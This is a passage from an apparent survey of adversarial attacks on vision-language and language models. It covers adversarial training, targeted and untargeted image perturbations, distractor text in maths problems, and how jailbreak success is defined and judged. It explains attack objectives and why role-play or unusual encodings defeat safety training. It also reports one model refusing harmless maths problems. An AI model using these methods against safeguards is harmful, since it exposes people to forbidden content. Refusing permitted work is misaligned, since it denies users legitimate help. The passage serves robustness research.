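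The attacker solves the inner maximisation by choosing the worst δ for each training example, and the developer solves the outer minimisation by adjusting the weights θ so that the loss is low even in that case. The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights. If the developer attacked the training images only once and trained on the results, the model would resist those particular changes, but a new search against the new weights could find others. Adversarial training therefore attacks the current model before every update. With three attack steps per update, it needs about four times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

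Exact maximisation is out of reach, so developers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient ascent. Malik and colleagues compared one, three and five steps for LLaVA. Under the multi-stage attack, VQAv2 accuracy was 27.3% with one step, 30.2% with three and 29.8% with five. Using one step therefore gave the least protection, and five steps did not improve on three.

The choice of starting encoder mattered much more. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder, the average CIDEr score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the multi-stage attack stayed near zero. They then started from an encoder that its developers had already trained adversarially on a very large collection of images and captions. Adversarial training now raised average accuracy on image questions under the multi-stage attack from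 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered it by 2.5 points on unaltered images. Malik and colleagues conclude that training the rest of the model cannot make up for fragile visual features.

Schlarmann and colleagues applied the min-max idea to the features themselves. They trained a new encoder φ to minimise

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ_orig(x)‖² over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ_orig is the original CLIP encoder. The attacker tries to move the features away from their original values, much as in Zini and colleagues' attack, and training pulls them back. This needs no labels, and because the features of unaltered images stay close to the original ones, the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. Under the multi-stage attack with a budget of 4/255, LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO was 40.9 with the new encoder and 3.1 with the original. On unaltered images it fell from 115.5 to 102.4.

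### Untargeted goals for text-only models

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked translation and summarisation models. They left out the goal of changing the output in any way at all, because their method could reach it every time, sometimes by changing only a word such as "the". They replaced it with a non-overlapping attack, which succeeds if the output differs from the original output at every position. Their loss applies the margin idea to each position:

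L = ∑ max{−κ, z_t(s_t) − max z_t(w)}

Here s_t is the original word at position t, z_t(w) is the model's score for the word w at that position, and the inner maximum runs over all words except s_t. Minimising L pushes the score of each original word below that of another word. On three summarisation datasets, the attack succeeded for 84% to 86% of the texts by changing two or three words on average.

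Differing from the original at every position is neither necessary nor sufficient for an output to be wrong. If "Horses grazing in a field" becomes "Brown horses grazing in a field", every original word moves one place to the right, so the attack succeeds even though the caption is still correct. If "The drug is safe" becomes "The drug is unsafe", the attack fails because three of the four words are unchanged. Cheng and colleagues also describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but the test they applied was less strict. In one of their successful examples, both summaries contain "a", "the" and "world".

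TextAttack, a 2020 software library, includes this goal and another that minimises BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference. Minimising BLEU avoids the shifting problem, because BLEU does not require matching words to be in the same place, but a good paraphrase can still score badly.

The input needs checking as well. In one of Cheng and colleagues' translation examples, a sentence about a child splashing in the water became an ungrammatical one about children and "unionists". Even a faithful translation of the altered sentence would differ from the original translation. To check that meaning survived, they ran a sentiment classifier on 500 altered sentences and found a different sentiment in only 2.2%. But two sentences about entirely different things can have the same sentiment, so this is weak evidence that the correct output stayed the same.

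### Irrelevant text and reasoning accuracy

Maths problems avoid most of these difficulties. The right answer is usually a single number, which is easy to check, and adding an irrelevant sentence after the problem does not change it. The admissible set then consists of every version of the original problem with added text that does not affect the solution.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for such text automatically. One language model rewrote problems, a second tried to solve them, and a third checked the answers. To save money, they attacked DeepSeek V3 first, then tried the successful prompts on DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons at length before answering. The search fooled V3 on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of those prompts also fooled R1. Human reviewers found that only 60% of the prompts that fooled R1 kept the original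 problem's meaning. The rest may have had a different correct answer, which would make them failed attacks.

From the valid prompts, the researchers extracted three additions that fit any problem: general advice about saving money, a remark about how much cats sleep, and a question hinting at a wrong number. They tested these on 225 problems and counted a problem as an error if any of the three led to a wrong answer. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose to 8.0%, 2.83 times its normal rate.

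These combined figures give the attacker three tries. If 1.5% is R1's error rate on a single try, three independent tries without an attack would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%. Real errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the true figures without an attack would be lower, but the comparison still exaggerates the effect. The results for single additions are better evidence. On R1, the three additions multiplied the error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If these are in the order the paper lists the additions, the remark about cats had no effect on R1, although Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The additions also made some responses much longer, which is a separate kind of harm.

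Text that nobody has optimised can lower accuracy too. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added a randomly chosen document to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 81.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition and from 84.4% to 72.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also had a language model write distractors resembling the question. On the competition problems, these cut DeepSeek R1's accuracy from 76.0% to 41.4% but gpt-oss-120b's only from 93.0% to 90.0%. An attacker who can choose the text should do at least as well as random text does on average.

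Results on school mathematics in Bangla are similar. In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points of accuracy when the problems contained irrelevant details, and the accuracy of a small model without reasoning training fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one dataset. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

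Newer models have done better on a related test. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rearranged competition problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or interleaving two problems, and told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped, while open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. The changes were fixed, so the results do not show how the same models would handle text optimised to mislead them. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the rearranged problems. If success is measured by lost accuracy, refusing to solve a harmless maths problem counts as a successful untargeted attack, even though the model has made no mathematical mistake.

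## Targeted attacks: pulling the output towards a chosen answer

A targeted attacker has picked an output t in advance and looks for the change to the image that makes it as likely as possible:

minimise −log p(t | x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A targeted attack uses the chosen answer t in place of the correct answer y used in an untargeted attack, and the attacker follows the gradient of the loss downwards instead of upwards.

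For text, this loss reflects the attacker's goal better than the untargeted loss, which can rise even if the output is only paraphrased. If the loss on t is below log 2 (about 0.69), an application that always takes the most probable token will output t exactly. At that loss, p(t | x + δ) is above 1/2, and so is every factor in the product, because no factor exceeds 1. Each token of t is therefore the most probable one at its step. The attack can also succeed at a higher loss, since a token may be the most probable one with a probability well under 1/2.

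### Fixed budgets, smallest changes and penalties

The formula above fixes the budget and asks how likely t can become. In the same notation, the smallest-change problem of Szegedy and colleagues is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and all pixel values must stay within their normal range. For a classifier, the two forms give the same information if they use the same measure of change, because an attacker can reach t within a budget ε exactly when the smallest change that reaches t is no larger than ε.

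The constraint is awkward for gradient methods because the label jumps from one value to another. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss:

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

They then searched for a value of c at which the solution reached the target label. This would give the smallest possible change if the loss were convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the change they found may be larger than necessary.

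Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the constant on the other term and tried seven replacements for the loss. The best was a targeted version of the margin loss:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g_t(x + δ), where g_t(x̃) = max(max f_i(x̃) − f_t(x̃), −κ)

The inner maximum runs over all labels except t, so g_t is negative only when t outscores every other label, whereas the untargeted version needs only one wrong label to outscore y.

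The choice of loss made a considerable difference. In the main comparison, on handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, four of the seven candidates always succeeded. Of those four, the usual negative log-likelihood needed the largest changes, with an average length of 4.35 against 3.47 for the margin loss. Another candidate used the target's probability directly. At the original image this probability is close to zero and small changes to the image barely affect it, so c had to be about a million on average for the search to make progress. Closer to the target, small changes affect the probability strongly, and with such a large c the search then does little to keep the total change small.

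### Why a chosen target is harder to reach

Suppose that a classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.90, label A 0.09 and label B 0.01. The gradient of the loss shows how each attack would like to move the three scores from which the classifier computes these probabilities:

| | Right label | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | −0.10 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Attack aimed at B | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |

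The untargeted attack mainly raises the score of A, which was already the highest-scoring wrong label. The targeted attack has to raise B, which had the lowest score, and it also lowers A, even though A would have satisfied an untargeted attacker.

A linear classifier shows what this costs in terms of the budget. Let the score of class i be w_i · x + b_i, and let m_t be the right class's lead over class t. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the lead can shrink by at most ε‖w_y − w_t‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of all the entries. The attacker achieves this by moving every pixel by ε in the direction that favours t over y. The budget at which t catches up is therefore

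ε_t = m_t / ‖w_y − w_t‖₁

With two wrong classes and invented numbers, this gives:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the right class, m_t | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| ‖w_y − w_t‖₁ | 50 | 60 |
| **Budget needed, ε_t** | **0.02** | **0.05** |
| Lead remaining at ε = 0.03 | −0.5 | 1.2 |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the two budgets are about 5 and 13 brightness levels out of 255. At ε = 0.03, an untargeted attack succeeds because the attacker can put A ahead of the right class by 0.5. An attack aimed at B fails because the right class stays at least 1.2 ahead of B. Even 0.05 may not be enough for B, since the formula compares B only with the right class, and A could still be ahead of both.

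Carlini and Wagner measured the same gap on a deep network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. Their attacks always succeeded, so the results show the average change each goal needed. To save time, they estimated the easiest and hardest cases from 100 sampled labels.

| Measure of the change | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value (0 to 1) | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
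| Euclidean length | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Number of pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Reaching the least likely target took about 2.5 times the untargeted budget when the budget limited the change to each pixel, but more than 100 times when it limited the number of changed pixels. How much harder a targeted attack is therefore depends heavily on which changes are allowed. Under the per-pixel limit, even the hardest target required changing each pixel by less than three brightness levels.

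The number of steps also matters, because a single gradient is enough to move the output off the right answer but doesn't reliably lead to a particular wrong one. Carlini and Wagner ran the one-step fast gradient sign method with whatever budget worked best for each image. It always caused some error, but it reached a random target only 2% of the time and never reached the least likely target. Its many-step version reached the random target 99% of the time and the least likely target 98% of the time.

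### The same comparison on a vision-language model

Schlarmann and Hein ran targeted attacks on OpenFlamingo as well as the untargeted ones they tested with increasing numbers of steps. They used the same 100 photographs, optimiser and budget of one brightness level for both, so only the objective differed.

| Steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
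| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

On a larger sample of unaltered photographs, the model scored about 84, so ten steps of the untargeted attack cut the caption score by more than half. The targeted attack had no successes after the same number of steps.

Part of this difference comes from how the attacks were measured. CIDEr falls gradually as captions get worse, but a targeted attack counted as successful only if the output contained the exact target caption. The targeted attack may have been making that caption steadily more likely for many steps before its first success. An attacker who needs the exact sentence still has to run those extra steps.

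The model appears to resist 88% of targeted attacks when they run for 100 steps, but it resists only 17% when they run for 5,000 with the same budget. Stopping early can therefore overstate robustness even more in a targeted evaluation than in an untargeted one.

The targeted attack also needed more of its pixel changes than the untargeted attack did at the smallest budget. When Schlarmann and Hein kept only the largest 60% of the changes and undid the rest, the untargeted attack still lowered the CIDEr score to about 25 at that budget. With a budget of four levels, 60% of the changes was enough for a strong targeted attack.

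### Longer targets

Schlarmann and Hein also compared two target captions, "Please reset your password" and "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination". With 500 steps, a budget of one brightness level and no example images in the prompt, they obtained the first from 51.66% of photographs and the second from 4%. With a budget of four levels, the rates were 100% and 83.8%.

A longer target is harder because one change to the image has to make every target token the most likely choice at its step. But length does not explain the whole gap. The second caption has eight words and the first has four, so if all words were equally hard and independent, the second caption's success rate would be the square of the first's, about 27% instead of 4%. The second caption may have been a less natural description of a photograph, or 500 steps may have been too few for it. Schlarmann and Hein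 got better results for it with 5,000 steps. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it used only two captions, which differ in content as well as length.

Some of the failed attacks on the longer caption still produced part of it. At the larger budget, the outputs had a BLEU score, which gives credit for shared word sequences, of 89.55 out of 100, several points above the exact-match rate. An attacker who wants to spread a false claim about vaccines may be satisfied with output close to the target, so the exact-match test understates the danger here.

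OpenFlamingo can also take several captioned example images before the photograph in question. At the smallest budget, letting the attacker alter four example images as well as the photograph raised success from 53.2% to 86.0% for the short caption and from 4.3% to 23.2% for the long one. Access to the example images enlarged the admissible set without changing the success set.

### Matching image features

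A target sentence that answers one question may not answer another. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) optimised images so that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL would give a fixed description when asked for the main object. The attack worked reasonably well for that question and a similar yes-or-no question. When they asked for a free description, the model usually did not describe the target as the main object. They also cite earlier work that, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, made LLaVA output a fixed string 94% of the time but could not make it consistently assert a false fact.

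A second family of attacks leaves the response out of the objective and changes the features that the image encoder produces. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared two versions:

maximise v(x̃) · u(t) (match a text)

maximise v(x̃) · v(x_t) (match an image)

Here v(x̃) is the list of numbers that an image encoder produces for the altered image, and u(t) is the list that a text encoder, trained together with the image encoder, produces for the text t. The image x_t shows what the target text describes, and the attacker can make it with an image generator. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to measure their similarity.

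Text matching scored higher than image matching on the encoder under attack, but the ranking reversed when Zhao and colleagues gave the altered images to other vision-language models and compared the responses with the target text. On one version of CLIP, the similarity to the target text was 0.570 for an image altered by text matching and 0.302 for one altered by image matching. A generated picture of what the text described scored 0.313. For BLIP, a captioning model, the similarity between the response and the target text was 0.450 with unaltered images, 0.483 after text matching and 0.755 after image matching.

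If an altered image matches a sentence more closely than a real picture of the same scene does, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of one encoder. Zhao and colleagues also suspect overfitting. These similarity scores are not success rates, since unrelated captions already score the baseline of 0.450.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. At each step, their method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the altered image and moves the crop's features, as computed by several encoders, towards those of the target image. Matching the whole image instead gave the highest similarity on those encoders but the lowest success rate on the commercial models they attacked.

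An attacker can also score the response itself. Zhao and colleagues started from an image that already matched the target's features, added many small random changes to it and compared the model's responses with the target text. They used the changes that brought the response closer to the target to decide how to adjust the image. For LLaVA, this raised the similarity from 0.400 to 0.542, compared with 0.388 for unaltered images. This objective is closer to the attacker's goal, but every step requires many queries.

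### One encoder, two goals

Zini and colleagues also ran a targeted version of their encoder attack. Instead of pushing the altered image's features away from the original ones, it pulls them towards those of a target image:

minimise D(v(x̃), v(x_t))

The test paired 1,000 photographs with random targets, so an attack might have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. A small language model judged whether the new description agreed with the target. The table gives success rates, from 0 to 1, for two perturbation budgets.

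| Model | Untargeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Zini and colleagues conclude that disrupting a model's interpretation is much easier than steering it, and describe Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks. The first conclusion agrees with the other experiments, but the second needs better evidence. Every change allowed at a budget of 0.05 is also allowed at 0.20, so the best achievable success rate can't be lower at the larger budget. The measured rate stayed near 2% as the budget quadrupled, which may mean that the search is failing. The attack ran for only 50 steps, and Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack, which used a different loss, had reached only 12% success after 100 steps.

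Zhang and colleagues obtained much higher rates on Qwen2.5-VL with a smaller budget. Their method, TokRA, aligns each visual token of the altered image with the token at the same position in the target image:

maximise the average of cos(v_i(x̃), v_i(x_t)) over all positions i

where v_i is the vector for position i and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. At 8/255, or about 0.03, this attack succeeded 66.1% of the time under a stricter test than the one Zini and colleagues used. The image pairs differed, and the versions of the model may have differed too, but a gap between 9.2% and 66.1% suggests that the earlier figure says more about the attack than about the model.

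### Adding the target and removing the original

A classifier outputs a single label, so a new label replaces the old one, but a description can mention both the original object and the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model, in answer to separate questions about the same altered image, named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present and denied that the original object was there.

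On Qwen3-VL with a budget of 2/255, TokRA made the model confirm the target in 35.0% of cases but met the full test in only 8.7%. At 4/255 the figures were 80.6% and 38.2%, and at 8/255 they were 98.3% and 64.4%. The target thus often appears at budgets too small to remove the original. In those cases, the model often blends the two into one plausible scene. Even in one successful attack, it described the target photograph's tabby cat lying on the original's sunlit stone steps.

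Two other attacks each managed only part of the task. The fixed-description attack, whose loss has no term for the original object, often added the target but did poorly at removing the original. Its strict success rate stayed around 24% when the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. An attack that Zhang and colleagues had adapted from an untargeted method was better at removing the original than at adding the target. Over the same budget range, the share of cases in which the model denied that the original object was present rose from 7.5% to 31%, but the model named the target only about 0.5% of the time, and the attack never passed the full test.

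### When the target is a meaning

Feature matching changes the success set as well as the loss. The attacker no longer insists on one string and accepts any response that means roughly the same thing:

S = {y : similarity(y, t) ≥ τ}

The attack is still targeted because the attacker fixes t in advance, but someone has to choose the similarity measure and the threshold τ. A lower threshold lets less similar responses count as successes, so the success rate can rise but not fall.

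Li and colleagues show how much this choice matters. They attacked GPT-4o with 100 images. When success meant a similarity score above 0.3 from a language model, the rate was 95%. They also labelled each target image with a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". The response matched at least one keyword in 82% of cases, half of them in 54% and all of them in 13%. These results would be good enough for an attacker who only wants a child to appear in the description, but the attack would usually fail for one who needs the whole scene.

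The target image can also be too specific. A picture of a cat by a window shows one breed in one kind of light, and matching its features means matching those details too. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) generates several pictures from the target text, keeps those that fit the text best and moves the altered image towards a weighted mixture of them. It matches features from the encoder's intermediate layers as well as its final output. With a budget of 8/255, the method reached the target meaning on LLaVA for 96.4% of images, compared with 61.0% for Zhao and colleagues' image matching. The experiment compares whole methods, so the additional pictures account for only part of the improvement.

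Some targets are also easier than others. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a successor to M-Attack, reports that successful attacks on GPT-5, Claude 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to use neat target images with the subject near the centre. A success rate averaged over such targets would overstate how well an attacker can steer the output towards an arbitrary scene.

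### Aiming at every wrong answer in turn

Targeted attacks can also make an untargeted evaluation stronger. *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) treats an untargeted attack as a targeted one with many acceptable labels. An evaluator can therefore run one attack per wrong label and keep the best result. For a classifier, the two approaches have the same optimum:

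max over δ of max over t ≠ y of [f_t(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)] = max over t ≠ y of max over δ of [f_t(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)]

Running a separate targeted attack for each wrong label can find errors that an untargeted attack misses, because gradient searches can get stuck and an untargeted search usually moves towards the wrong label that is closest at the start. If the evaluator could solve both the untargeted and targeted problems exactly, the separate attacks would add nothing.

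A variation on the linear example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that ‖w_y − w_B‖₁ is 200 instead of 60. Reaching class B now takes a budget of only 0.015, less than the 0.02 for A, although the right class still leads B by 3.0 and A by only 1.0. With a budget of 0.018, a search that targets A leaves the right class ahead of A by 0.1 and may report that the classifier is robust, but an attack aimed at B puts B ahead of the right class by 0.6.

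Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for targeting every incorrect label and keeping the result closest to the original image. With a thousand labels, targeting every incorrect one takes 999 searches per image, so they sampled 100 labels. In their experiment, attacks on random targets needed changes three times as large as untargeted attacks did, so an evaluator who tried only one random target would make the network look much more robust than it is.

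An evaluator can't target every possible wrong answer from a model that writes free text, but can try a few. Schlarmann and colleagues did this by adding attacks towards fixed irrelevant words to their multi-stage evaluation. Any wrong output then counts as a success, even if it isn't the target. Attacks often produce a wrong output without reaching their target. On LLaVA-NeXT, a larger successor to LLaVA, Wang and colleagues' attack made the description wrong for 92.6% of images but reached the target for only 73.4%. On LLaVA, two older attacks fooled the model at similar rates, 88.0% and 88.9%, but the first reached its target for 61.0% of images and the second for 42.4%.

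## Jailbreaks: reaching any answer in a forbidden set

A targeted attacker who wants the caption "Please reset your password" needs those four words, whereas a jailbreaker can accept any response that carries out the forbidden request q. The set of successful responses, H(q), is therefore far larger than a targeted attacker's, but nobody can say exactly what belongs in it.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) considers a prompt P that asks for something the developer trained the model to avoid. It defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to P by submitting a modified prompt P′. The outcome falls into one of three classes: the model refuses P′, it gives an on-topic answer to P, or the result is unclear, as when the model explains how to make a bath bomb after a request for a bomb. Only an on-topic answer to P counts as a success for the attacker.

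Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark with 100 misuse requests, write the search in one line:

find P ∈ T* subject to JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here P is the attacker's prompt, T* is the set of token sequences of any length, LLM(P) is the model's response and G is the harmful goal. G appears only inside the judge, and P does not have to resemble G or any other prompt.

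*SoK*, whose judge also checks the response against the original request, adds the condition that the model would normally refuse that request, since a model that answers the plain request doesn't need to be jailbroken. Wei and colleagues applied a similar condition to the larger of their two test sets. They kept only the 317 prompts that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer without an attack, so any success on that set came from the attack.

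### Why the answer has to fit the request

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, split success into two conditions. The response must violate the developer's safety policy, and it must address the harmful instruction. If V is the set of responses that violate the policy and R(q) the set of responses that address q, then

H(q) = V ∩ R(q)

One of the goals in JailbreakBench is a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their login details. Four possible responses show why both conditions are necessary:

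| Response | Violates the policy | Addresses the request | Successful jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | No | No | No |
| A general description of such emails, with nothing usable | No | Partly | No |
| A string of racist insults | Yes | No | No |
| A convincing fake email from a bank | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge that ignored the request would count the insults as a success. This could inflate the results of an attack that mainly makes the model behave erratically. If 100 attempts produced 30 strings of insults and 10 phishing emails, it would report a success rate of 40%, although only 10% of the attempts gave the attacker what they wanted.

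A judge who sees only the rewritten prompt and the response can make two kinds of error. The pupil who received a list of essay topics got a full answer to the reworded prompt but no essay, so the judge could record a jailbreak that did not happen. Another pupil might ask for a sample text to illustrate a guide to essay writing and receive a complete essay on the set topic. The judge would see this as ordinary help and record no jailbreak.

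The definitions also differ in how good the answer has to be. Wei and colleagues did not score quality or accuracy, because they were studying whether attacks get past refusals. *SoK* requires the response to fulfil the malicious intent, which seems to exclude instructions that don't work. Wei and colleagues add that jailbroken responses often appeared informative and accurate. This is weak evidence, because people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, as Rando and colleagues point out. The looser test can measure whether refusal training holds, but estimating real danger requires the stricter one.

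### The ideal objective

If the attacker knew H(q), the right loss would be

minimise −log Σ p(y|x̃) over x̃ ∈ A(q), where the sum runs over all y ∈ H(q)

The sum is the probability that the model gives some forbidden answer, P(Y ∈ H(q) | x̃). In the earlier five-output example, inputs a, b and c have losses of 2.5, 3.0 and 0.69, so this objective correctly selects c.

The sum belongs inside the logarithm because a jailbreaker needs only one forbidden answer. Suppose one input gives two forbidden answers a probability of 0.25 each, while another gives them 0.499 and 0.001. Both inputs produce a forbidden answer half the time, so both have a loss of 0.69. If the attacker instead added up the separate losses of the two answers, the totals would be 2.8 and 7.6, and the search would favour the first input only because it makes every forbidden answer fairly likely.

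The gradient shows how the objective adapts to the model:

∇ log Σ p(y|x̃) = Σ w_y ∇ log p(y|x̃), with w_y = p(y|x̃) / P(Y ∈ H(q) | x̃)

Each forbidden answer has a weight equal to its share of the total forbidden probability. For input a, the two forbidden answers have probabilities 0.05 and 0.03, so their weights are 0.625 and 0.375. The search therefore focuses mainly on the forbidden answers that the model is already most likely to give. A targeted attack puts all the weight on one answer chosen in advance, however unlikely the model is to give it.

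Nobody can compute this sum, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. A program can calculate the probability of any one of them but can't go through them all. It also can't safely discard groups of responses based on their opening words, since a response that opens with agreement may still contain a refusal in the next sentence.

Sampling avoids the enumeration, but Geisler and colleagues note that it is inefficient because a safety-trained model rarely gives harmful responses at the start of an attack. If one response in a thousand is harmful, a hundred samples will contain no harmful response about 90% of the time. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is often no single exact target, so the attacker has to generate a long response token by token before checking it, and then trace the gradient back through every step. Attackers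 therefore optimise a substitute, most often the probability of a fixed compliant opening.

### No agreed definition of harm

Unlimited computing power would still not be enough, because someone has to decide which responses belong in the sum.

Success is easier to judge when the attack targets a narrower property. Carlini and colleagues attacked models to make them produce toxic language, partly because a program can roughly recognise it. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained a word from a list, a definition they call extremely simplistic. The list defines the success set exactly, but that set includes responses that quote a slur to condemn it and leaves out insults in polite words.

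Philosophers have not agreed on a general definition of harm either. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, report that no existing philosophical definition accounts for all the examples critics have raised, and that some writers have proposed giving up the concept. Their own definition uses a formal model of cause and effect and compares the actual outcome with a default level of wellbeing.

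Three years later, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still divides formal definitions of harm into two groups: causal accounts, on which a decision harms a person if it causes harm to them, and counterfactual accounts, on which it harms them if they would have been better off without it. The two could give different results when a chatbot gives a criminal instructions available on any search engine. The victim would have been no better off if the chatbot had refused, so its answer did no harm on the counterfactual account. A causal account could still count the answer as harmful, because the criminal used it.

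Both accounts concern what an action does to a person, but H(q) is a set of texts, and instructions injure people only when someone follows them. To decide which texts belong in H(q), we would need both a definition of harm and a prediction of what readers will do with each text.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) distinguishes between harm caused by a single output, such as a slur, and harm that appears only across many outputs. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless on its own, but a model that calls doctors "he" far more often than any other pronoun may cause harm. No forbidden set S can capture this second kind of harm, because whether a response belongs to S doesn't depend on the model's other responses.

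In practice, researchers use a developer's policy in place of a definition of harm. Chen and colleagues treat the policy as a yes-or-no function of the output, and JailbreakBench takes its ten categories from OpenAI's usage policies. It is easier to judge whether a response breaks a written rule than whether it is harmful, though the rules vary between companies. JailbreakBench also includes 100 harmless requests on the same topics, and Chao and colleagues say that providers may disagree about whether a model should refuse some of them. Even so, when three experts labelled 200 responses to jailbreak prompts for the benchmark, they agreed about 95% of the time. The lack of a definition of harm is therefore a serious obstacle to optimisation and proof, but it does not make every judgement arbitrary.

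Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, argue that a judge able to detect jailbreaks perfectly would solve the jailbreak problem, because the developer could run it on every response and withhold whatever it flagged. This argument has a gap, because their judge is given the original malicious request q, while a developer has only the rewritten prompt. However, a perfect judge of policy violations would be enough even without q, since blocking everything in V would also block H(q).

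### Why there is usually no perturbation budget

In an untargeted attack, the pixel budget keeps the test fair by preventing the attacker from changing the right answer, for example by replacing a cat with a dog. Rando and colleagues set out the usual view that jailbreaks don't need this protection, because a forbidden answer is forbidden however the attacker asked for it. The submitted prompt does not appear in the jailbreak test, Y ∈ H(q), so the attacker can rewrite it completely without making the test unfair.

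Rando and colleagues are not persuaded that defending against jailbreaks is simpler than defending an image classifier, because a language model can express the same knowledge in many ways and an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They report that some researchers consider it simpler because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas a classifier has to call guacamole "guacamole" while never giving a cat that label.

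Without a budget, the attacker can also use prompts unlike any in the model's safety training. Wei and colleagues trace many jailbreaks to a mismatch between pretraining and safety training. The model learns to read unusual formats and encodings during pretraining, but its safety training covers a much narrower range of prompts. When a prompt falls outside that range, the model may comply with a request it would normally refuse.

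They also describe a conflict between objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Role-play can do this because the model has learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to stay in character. In 2023, Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to build attacks that succeeded on over 96% of their test prompts, including all 32 that they had adapted from the developers' own safety tests. Rando and colleagues allow that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they argue that worst-case security has barely improved.

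Jailbreak studies that set no budget may still restrict which part of the input the attacker controls, without limiting its content. Wei and colleagues do not let the attacker change the developer's instructions or the message history, and Boreiko and colleagues also forbid writing the start of the model's reply.

### When the same answer is acceptable

The claim that a forbidden answer is always forbidden fits some content well. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI says that its models should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb, so rewording the request does not make the answer acceptable.

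Other answers are acceptable in one setting and not in another. "Yes, go ahead" is harmless if someone asks whether to take an umbrella, but dangerous if they ask whether to stop taking their heart medication. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) measured how much the preceding conversation helps a program classify replies by safety. The program's score for recognising safe replies rose from 81.2 out of 100 with the reply alone to 86.8 with the conversation included.

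*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tests vision-language models on variants of one situation where a change of context changes the right action. The score combines how well a model diagnoses the situation with whether it acts correctly across each pair of variants. When the change was in the rules, a model trained for this task scored 70.18%, while the larger of its two base models scored 17.71%. The policy function that Chen and colleagues use takes only the output as input, so it can't represent such cases.

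For content of this kind, the success set has to depend on the prompt as well as the response, and the difficulty that the pixel budget was meant to solve returns. Suppose a model may tell a locksmith, but not a burglar, how to open a certain lock, and it tells a burglar who claims to be a locksmith. The model answered properly under a policy that accepts the user's claim, but the attack succeeded under *SoK*'s test, because the response fulfils the burglar's original request.

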